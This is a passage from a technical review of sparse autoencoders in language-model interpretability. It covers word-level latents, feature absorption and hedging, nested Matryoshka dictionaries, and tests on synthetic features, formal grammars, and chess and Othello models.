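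Cho and colleagues found that in layer 0, two thirds of the latents that passed stood for words between the 1,000th and 10,000th most common, and only 5.7% stood for the 1,000 most common. This fits poorly with the frequency argument, because if frequency were all that mattered, the most common words should get dedicated latents first. Cho and colleagues suggest that models handle very common words through context, but this cannot easily explain a result from layer 0, where there is no context yet.

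They also report that single-token latents are rarer in Gemma 2 2B than in GPT-2 small, and rarer still in Gemma 2 9B. With only three models, they treat this trend as descriptive. Their layer-by-layer counts for the Gemma models are weak evidence of how common word latents are, because the method selects only from the top 1% of latents in each layer and so could not have shown that they were common.

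### A lookup table for words

If word latents exist mainly to reconstruct words, an SAE that gets the words for free should have room for something else. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation used earlier, their "tokenized" SAE computes

x̂ = Dz + b + W(t)

where W(t) is the table's vector for the current token t. Each vector starts as a scaled-down copy of the activation that the token produces when fed in alone, and training then adjusts it. The encoder has the same form as before, so the latents can still respond to anything in the activation, including the current word.

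At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the tokenized SAEs used about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the method on Pythia-1.4B, which is about 11 times larger, and measured how much its prediction loss rose when it ran on the reconstructions.

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Rise in loss, ordinary TopK SAE | Rise in loss, tokenized SAE |
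|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table removes 41% of the damage at layer 12 but only 22% at layer 20. This is what one would expect if the current word became less dominant in later layers, though the SAEs were trained only briefly.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the table adds about 50,000 vectors to a GPT-2 dictionary of only 12,288. A reader of the *Tokenized SAEs* post asked whether an ordinary SAE with as many vectors would do as well. The researchers replied that a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents beat an ordinary one with about 49,000. However, they had trained on fewer than half as many tokens as in their main comparison, and the ordinary SAE was improving slightly faster when training ended. Tokenized SAEs also tend to have more dead latents, up to twice as many as ordinary TopK SAEs.

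To find out whether the remaining latents are more abstract, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. Their complexity scale runs from 1, for single tokens, to 5, for deep semantics. The lookup table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for the basic ReLU design. They call these results preliminary because the samples are small.

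Bloom's SAE, whose word latents prompted the study, scored 2.5 without a lookup table, so the improvement over it is only about half a point. When Dooms and Wilhelm listed roughly the first 25 latents of their tokenized TopK SAE, only one followed the overall theme of a passage (film plots). Most of the others they could classify responded to parts of words, pairs of words or short phrases. So the table may have replaced latents for single words mostly with latents for slightly longer local patterns.

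### Words in context

A latent that fires on only one word can still depend on context. For example, Bricken and colleagues' latent for "the" in mathematical text does not fire on most uses of the word.

Dooms and Wilhelm tried to measure this dependence. They took the text on which a latent fired most strongly, fed in only its last token, then the last two, and so on, and noted when the latent began to fire. Latents in layer 5 needed very few tokens, while those in layer 10 more often needed longer text. Some latents in the later layer therefore combine the current word with the preceding text.

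In a comment on the post, they report that when they removed the word directions from the encoder's input, latents such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge tended not to fire. That latent normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", each in the right context. The SAE apparently used the current word to help recognise the bridge, so a latent that responds to a word can also respond to a concept. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that word patterns and reasoning often occur together, and that sparsity can cause a latent to concentrate on the words.

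Word latents can also affect what a model predicts. Cho and colleagues removed latents whose decoder vectors point along a particular word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. In 178 of 208 layers, across five models, this reduced the model's tendency to predict that word next more than removing comparable latents did. Some effect is unsurprising, because they chose the latents for their alignment with the word. But in eight of nine further tests, the effect was still larger than for other latents that were just as closely aligned with a word.

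### Is the language model itself local?

The discussion so far has treated word latents as a bias of the SAE, but the SAE may be accurate, and activations may really be mostly about the last few words. GPT-2 certainly keeps track of the current word. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the activation at the end of a 128-token prompt with every vector in their trained lookup table. The closest vector identified the exact last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. If activations contain little besides information about recent words, a better SAE would not find many more concepts.

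The argument is about what makes up most of an activation, and it seems at least partly right about that for GPT-2 small. But the *Tokenized SAEs* post states that the model predicts text less well with activations computed from only the last few tokens than with activations computed from the full context. The earlier context's contribution is small in squared error but matters to the model's output, and an SAE trained on squared error gives it little weight.

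Other measurements suggest that context makes up a large part of the activation. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) rebuilt each activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, they could account for up to 80% of its variance. This is compatible with the resemblance to single words, because the two shares can overlap, for instance when the earlier text contains the same word. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separates the token's embedding from what context contributes. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the length of the contextual part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23.

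In larger models, the latents also become less local with depth. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, studied public SAEs for five models, including Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each latent, they measured the average number of consecutive tokens on which it stays active. The median rose with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Latents that fire more often will have longer runs by chance. To control for this, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order, and the rise largely disappeared.

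A long run rules out a latent that fires on one word and nothing else, but it doesn't prove that the latent tracks meaning, since a latent for indented text could stay active through a whole page of code. Cagnetta and Acevedo also found signs that SAEs miss some of the lasting content. Within long runs, activations at different tokens resemble one another. When they subtracted everything the active latents contributed, between about a third and just over half of this resemblance remained.

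*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the activations contain such content. Its SAEs, trained on the average activation of a whole passage, identified the high-level concepts in long documents more reliably than an SAE that encodes each token separately. Bhalla and colleagues also recovered the subject of exam questions better from the same models' activations by changing only how the SAE was trained. Neither change should have helped if the models themselves encoded only local patterns.

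## How co-occurring concepts distort latents: the first-letter experiment

A latent for a general property can fail to fire on a word that has its own latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent. The latent for "short" also carries the information that the word begins with S, so the general latent can stay at zero without harming the reconstruction. The researchers call this feature absorption and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

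A word's first letter is part of its spelling, not its meaning, but it is useful as a test because anyone can check the right answer for every word, which is rarely possible for abstract concepts. Researchers can therefore measure a latent's sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues could not do rigorously.

### Finding the missing words

Most experiments used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. The researchers also trained their own SAEs on two smaller open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model had to give.

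For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, on the activations at the word. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the researchers looked for the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to it. Each letter had one clear candidate, or at most a couple, but no SAE performed as well as the probes. At a low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, and at a high L0 the reverse was true.

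The "starts with S" latent comes from layer 3, in an SAE with an L0 of 59. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, is 0.81 out of a possible 1. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. The latent that fires instead responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder vector points only slightly in the probe's direction, about a fifth as much as the S latent's does. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

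Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's S direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore uses the S direction to spell "short", and the SAE has unexpectedly put that direction in the "short" latent.

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first collect the latents that track a letter, adding one at a time as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03. They then take the words the probe gets right but on which none of these latents fires. A word counts as absorbed if a single other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right.

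The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

The original test probably misses some cases, because it ignores words whose first letter is spread over several latents and words on which the letter latent fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a graded version of the test, which measures how much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones. It also extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

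### Why sparsity causes absorption

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". The word "sand" gives (1, 0). The word "short" gives (1, 1), because it always starts with S. An SAE with two latents can describe these words in two ways:

| | Latents active on "sand" | Latents active on "short" | Reconstruction of "short" | L0 on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
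| Separate latents | S | S and "short" | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | 2 |
| Absorption | S | "short" | (1, 1) | 1 |

Absorption needs two changes. The decoder vector of the "short" latent becomes (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), so it also supplies the S. The encoder vector of the S latent becomes (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so its match with "short" is 1 − 1 = 0 and it does not fire, while its match with "sand" is still 1.

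Both solutions reconstruct both words perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. If a text contains "short" five times and 95 other words that start with S, the latents' values add up to 95 + 5 × 2 = 105 with separate latents and to 100 with absorption. The SAE gets a lower loss by leaving a hole in the S latent. (Many SAEs fix the length of decoder vectors at one. The "short" latent must then fire at 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than 2.)

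Chanin and colleagues prove this for any degree of absorption. If the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, the average sum of the two latents' values is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of activations with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the loss is lowest at δ = 1, which is complete absorption. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they have the same incentive, because a latent that stays off leaves room for another one that can improve the reconstruction.

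The imaginary latent for French recipes in the first section also made the activations sparser, but it made the reconstruction slightly worse. Absorption does not worsen the reconstruction, so explained variance cannot be used to detect it. Auto-interpretability scores may not help either, because the label "words that start with S" is right nearly every time the latent fires, and a test on a few dozen snippets is unlikely to include the exceptions.

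When the four features in a toy model occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them exactly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE produced the pattern in the table. Imperfect overlap also distorted the latents. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent still fired on the combination, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

The same pressure can also erase the specific concepts. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a family of concepts such as fruit, with k members active at once, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α. If the model is penalised by λ for each active latent, separate latents add kλ to the loss. A single latent for the family adds only λ but leaves an error of kα², so its total loss is lower once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). On synthetic data, the switch to a single latent happened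 within 15% of this value in all 30 settings they tried.

Absorption also affects latents that track meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, a single latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent no longer fired on them. Anyone looking only at the general latent would conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

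### Splitting, and the search for canonical units

The San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrated feature splitting, and absorption is a harmful form of it. Ordinary splitting can be harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. Together they cover the letter, and both are easy to label. With absorption, the exceptions to a latent's apparent rule look arbitrary, and the examples that activate the latent don't reveal them.

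Splitting raises the question of whether any dictionary size is the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by "stitching", moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent contributes something new. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice.

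They did this with SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. As a shortcut, they classed a latent as new if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the smallest, including one for "make sure". Adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so its dictionary was incomplete.

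The other latents mostly covered the same information as before, but with fewer active at a time. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active each time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active each time. This is sparser but no longer represents blue and square as separate concepts.

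To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It describes each decoder vector as a sum of about four out of 2,304 parts, and its parts resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE. Some examples:

| Latent | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | An initial capital E, fame, science, outer space, electricity, things German |
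| Rugby | An initial R, Ireland, sport, leagues, actions |
| Android | Operating systems, mobile phones, cities in California |

The first two rows include initial letters, as one would expect if these latents had absorbed them. GPT-4o-mini could also usually identify a latent from descriptions of its parts, picking the right one out of five 73% of the time.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. The remaining 45% may include information specific to Einstein, beyond his being a famous German scientist. Leask and colleagues show that latents share parts, but the language model could still also represent Einstein as a unit.

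A dictionary can even split a concept that has no natural parts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points around a circle got a slightly lower loss by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc. The paper warns that this could use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer features.

### Small dictionaries and low L0

Large dictionaries cause splitting and absorption, but choosing a small one creates the opposite problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When the dictionary has no room for two correlated features, a single latent becomes a mixture of both.

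This time, the reconstruction error causes the distortion. Suppose 30% of activations are (1, 0), containing only a general feature, another 10% are (1, 1), containing a specific feature as well, and the rest are zero. The SAE has a single latent, whose encoder and decoder vectors are the same.

| Direction of the latent | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the general feature alone | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
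| (0.96, 0.28), a mixture | 0.078 | 0.462 | 0.070 |

The mixture is worse on the more common activations but better on average. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, since the latent fires on the same activations either way. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should now lose the components that belong to the new ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the old decoder vectors shifted along the new directions by more than chance at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much larger in small dictionaries. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which fired on links to style sheets in web pages after training. The existing latent that changed most along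 the new direction was one for "rel", an attribute that such links use.

A low L0 causes similar mixing even if the dictionary has room for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. When only five latents could fire, a trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the dictionary of true features had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the true features, and the usual comparison of SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0 would favour the wrong dictionary. In a smaller model with two active features on average, an L0 of 1.8 was low enough to make an SAE that started from the correct solution begin to mix features.

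Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but many latents stay correct, whereas setting it too low affects every latent. The paper's example of what to expect in language is a latent for French poetry that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* instead measures the average similarity between decoder vectors, which should rise when latents mix the same features. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and those of Bhalla and colleagues for Gemma 2 2B averaged 20. Some of the noisy latents that critics point to could therefore come from setting L0 too low.

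The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. The similarity measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one. The first-letter latents of Gemma Scope worked best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best value also differed between letters, so there may be no single L0 that suits every concept.

### Latents that make sense only together

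Co-occurring latents are not always a sign of error. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B that fire on the same tokens more often than expected from their individual frequencies. To compare common and rare latents fairly, they divided the number of tokens on which both latents in a pair fire by the number on which at least one fires.

One group in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has eight latents for the days of the week. Seven each fire on one day. The eighth fires together with any of the others when the day has no space in front of it. On its own, it looks like a second latent for Tuesday, and a label based on its strongest examples would miss the role of the missing space.

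A group of latents in Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. The relative strengths of two of these latents, one for "some of" and one for "all of", form a scale. The "some of" latent is stronger in "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger in "almost all of". In another group, for the word "how", several latents fire at once when it is unclear whether "how" introduces a question or a statement.

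These combinations look meaningful, but Clarke and colleagues are unsure whether they reflect the model or the SAE. The groups became smaller and less common as dictionaries grew. A small SAE has to combine latents because it has too few to give each case its own, and a larger one might use separate latents instead. Most latents in the groups could still be understood individually, so the Tuesday latent seems to be an exception.

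### Nested dictionaries

A simple change to training removes most absorption. Matryoshka SAEs contain several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. The version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents and five dictionaries. The smallest dictionary contains the first 2,048 latents, the next contains the first 6,144, and the largest contains them all. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

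If the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not, the smallest dictionary can't use the "short" latent to represent the word's first letter. Its reconstruction would be worse if the S latent didn't fire on "short", so the S latent has to keep firing there.

| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
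| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The latents were about as easy to label as those of the BatchTopK SAE and did better in sparse probing. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and is not a basic limit of SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs have a less visible drawback, hedging, because their inner dictionaries are small. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder vector, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight to make the two distortions partly cancel. In a toy model, this recovered the features almost perfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, weighting each dictionary at about 0.75 times the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. The right balance seems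 to differ between features, so they do not expect one setting to remove both problems.

### Whose co-occurrence is it?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a model may also represent concepts together if they always occur together in text. For example, it could well store the weekdays as one structure. There is some evidence for this, since Clarke and colleagues' weekday latents form a ring with the days in order, much like a ring that Engels and colleagues had earlier found in GPT-2. A group of latents that fire together may then be a fair description of something the model represents, although no single latent describes it.

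That reply doesn't work for first letters, because the experiment on "short" shows that the model uses the shared S direction even for a word on which the S latent does not fire. The Matryoshka results support this, since training with a different loss recovered one latent per letter from the same model. The gap is therefore in the dictionary rather than in what the model has learned. Nobody has done the equivalent test for Einstein or rugby, by removing one part of the latent and checking whether the model loses only the matching knowledge.

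Co-occurrence therefore helps determine where one latent ends and another begins, as do the dictionary size and L0 that the researcher chooses. But latents capture more than co-occurrence. The "short" latent includes the information that the word starts with S, which the model uses to spell.

In practice, this distortion mostly weakens claims that a latent covers every instance of a concept. A latent's label may correctly describe what it fires on, but its failure to fire is poor evidence that the concept is absent. These gaps could also make interventions unreliable. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off one letter latent and switching on another, the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

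## Tests where the true features are known

Researchers can't check most latents against a known answer, as they can with a word's spelling. If a latent in Gemma 2 2B seems to track sarcasm, they can test that label on new text, but they can't compare the latent with the model's own sarcasm feature, because they don't know whether the model has one or in which direction it lies. Some researchers therefore use settings where they know the answer. They either build artificial activations from features they choose, or train small networks on grammars and board games, where the rules determine what the network has to track.

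### Random directions as features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used very simple artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the features. To make an activation, they switched each feature on or off at random, with about 20 on at a time, gave the active ones a strength of around 1, and added them up. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity. The features also occurred independently, which removes the main cause of absorption and hedging.

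To score recovery, they took each true feature f and looked for the decoder vector d closest to it in direction:

recovery(f) = the highest cosine similarity between f and any d

A value of 1 means at least one latent points in exactly the right direction. By a rough calculation, 3,200 random latents would give a best match of about 0.35, so a value above 0.8 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

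The score is lenient in other ways. It ignores the encoder, so the "starts with S" latent in the absorption example would get a perfect score even though it doesn't fire on "short". The hedged latent (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.96.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the test twice, first with each feature active on one in 160 activations, then with frequencies ranging from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. The second version is closer to real SAEs, which have a long tail of rare latents.

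| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, only 3 of the 3,200 had a match above 0.8 in the BatchTopK SAE, yet it explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's result shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other types failed at a solvable problem. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little odd, since the number of active features varies in these data, and BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary too.

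With unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were common ones. The unequal frequencies largely explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. In this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. TopK may therefore have missed more than half of the features but few of those that fire on a typical activation. That would be good enough for some purposes, but not for finding a rare concept.

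The result may also help explain why common concepts were more likely to have a latent in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a question Templeton and colleagues had to leave open. In the artificial data, rare features are as strong as common ones whenever they are active, so SAE training alone can produce the bias toward common concepts, although Sonnet may also contribute to it.

TopK's success depends on choosing the right k, and nobody knows the right value for a real language model. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 artificial features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k at 20 but only 23.4% with k at 50 (cited in Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, 2026).

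### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Real concepts are related to one another, unlike random directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent are never active together. Some features also tend to occur together for reasons unrelated to the trees, and a few are far more common than the rest. On average, 34 features are active at once.

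The SAEs in this test have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features. At most a quarter of the features can have a latent of their own. The main score is an F1 score for how well each latent's firing predicts the firing of the feature it most resembles. Unlike cosine similarity, this score penalises absorption.

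The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, peaked at a score of about 0.88, well short of perfect. Linear probes, which learn from the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs again missed information that was available. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer cases but also give more false alarms, as it had for first letters.

The F1 of 0.88 measures how accurate an SAE's latents are on average, while the recovery rate of 7–9% is the share of true features that the SAE found, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

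However, researchers disagree about which SAE is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.31 at k = 20 and 0.38 at k = 100, compared with 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK. They had kept the training settings from their own experiment, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK. Korznikov and colleagues also call TopK's lead in their first test an artifact of that test's simplicity, because on a real model TopK SAEs did not clearly beat versions with some of their weights frozen at random values. Neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing an SAE for a language model.

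Both groups found that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering the true features. The clearest case is Matching Pursuit, a type of SAE that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the highest explained variance on SynthSAEBench but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its explained variance rose and its match with the true features got worse. A more flexible encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

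Known features also let researchers test the benchmarks they use on real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same artificial data and compared their benchmark scores with their true quality. One benchmark zeroes latents to remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. When it zeroed many latents, worse SAEs tended to get higher scores. Chanin could not check auto-interpretability scores this way, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words. These synthetic tests can therefore show whether an SAE finds the true features, but not whether its latents are readable or abstract.

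### Do artificial features resemble a language model's?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their data are a best case for SAEs. SAEs assume that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, and these data are built that way. If an SAE fails on them, the cause can't be that language models store their features in some other way.

But these data may be unusually hard in another respect. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension because real SAEs often have that ratio of latents to dimensions, but the same ratio causes far more interference in a small space. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features cause interference of around √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 on any one latent, almost half the strength of a feature that is really present. Roughly 40 of the absent features would match the activation as well as a typical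 active one does. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, 20 random features would cause interference of only about 0.09. A real activation may contain many more than 20 features, but nobody knows how many.

Korznikov and colleagues write that a more realistic setting would only be more difficult, but it could be easier if a language model's features are less crowded or more conveniently arranged. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are more cautious, acknowledging that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model.

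So we can infer very little from the recovery rates about how many of Claude's or Gemma's features an SAE finds. The result about explained variance still holds, because one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that good reconstruction proves recovery, and it doesn't have to resemble a language model. Two SAEs with an explained variance of 71% recovered 43% and less than 10% of the features, so the 71% can't by itself be evidence that an SAE has found the right ones. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a dictionary with more latents than dimensions supplies more candidate directions, but that this does not establish that they are the model's features.

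### Networks trained on simple grammars

Training a network on an artificial language avoids part of the problem, because researchers still know which properties matter but don't choose how the network represents them. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on three languages: matching brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. More than 99% of what each model generated was grammatical. The researchers then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and looked through the latents by hand.

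| Language | What the latent tracks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exactly one more expression is needed | 0.972 |
| Brackets | A nesting depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| English | Adjectives | 0.985 |
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 |

The arithmetic latent, which tracks how many more expressions are needed, is the strongest evidence of abstraction. In this language, operators come before their arguments, so a complete expression might be "plus 4 7". After "plus 4", one more expression is needed. After "plus plus 4", two more are needed, although the last two tokens are the same. The latent therefore cannot depend only on the current token and the one before it. The English latents are weaker evidence because the grammar has only ten adjectives and ten adverbs, and each word has only one part of speech. A list of the ten adjectives would predict the adjective latent as well as the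 general category "adjective" would.

Whether such latents appeared depended heavily on the training method. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were consistently worse than TopK SAEs at producing interpretable latents. Normalizing the activations also mattered. When Menon and colleagues ran the English model on TopK reconstructions, 92% of its sentences were grammatical on average, but normalizing both the inputs and the reconstructions reduced this to below 1%.

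They then tested whether the latents affected the output. For the arithmetic latent, they gave the model unfinished sequences and fixed the latent at zero, at its normal maximum or at the negative of that maximum. If the model used the latent to count, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In the four examples they show, which needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, the model always produced the correct number. Changing the adjective latent also had essentially no effect on the mix of words or on how often the sentences were grammatical.

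A latent can therefore match a property almost perfectly without controlling the behaviour that depends on it. It is less clear that the model ignores the property because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a model may not need a feature it normally uses if the same information is available elsewhere. The adjective latent in the table comes from an SAE that allows 128 active latents for an activation of 128 numbers, so other latents could easily carry the same information. This explanation is less convincing for the arithmetic latent, whose SAE allows only 16 active latents. Menon and colleagues also never raised a latent above its normal maximum, which Templeton and colleagues typically had to do to get interesting results from steering.

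Menon and colleagues restored some of the effect by changing the training loss. The new term takes two tokens from the same sequence, mixes their latents in some proportion, and penalises the SAE unless the model's output is the same mixture of the two original outputs. With this term, increasing the adjective latent made nouns more likely to come next, as the grammar requires. But when the effect was large, the sentences became much less grammatical. The method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which have the same possible successors wherever they occur. It found no latent for nouns, whose possible successors depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object, and it found nothing in the other two languages.

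### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a larger set of known properties. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained to predict moves, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The models are given only lists of moves, not the board. They need to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves, and earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the board from their activations.

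For each possible fact about a square, such as "there is a white knight on f3", Karvonen and colleagues found the latent that predicted it with the highest F1 score. Chess has 768 such facts and Othello has 128. The SAE's coverage is the average of these highest scores. For their other measure, board reconstruction, they found the latents for which some fact is true at least 95% of the time when they fire, then used all of these latents to fill in the board in new games. As a control, they trained SAEs on a copy of each model with random weights.

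| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is good evidence that SAEs can find something the model has learned. If the latents only reflected regularities in the lists of moves, the SAEs for the random models should have done about as well. The latents also capture more than local patterns. An Othello disc changes colour when the other player captures it, so the move that placed it isn't enough to determine its current colour. One chess latent fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are.

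The large gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that few facts about the board have their own latent. For example, a latent for a common arrangement of pieces can fire only when there is a knight on f3, but not fire for any other arrangement with a knight there. Several such latents together describe the board quite well.

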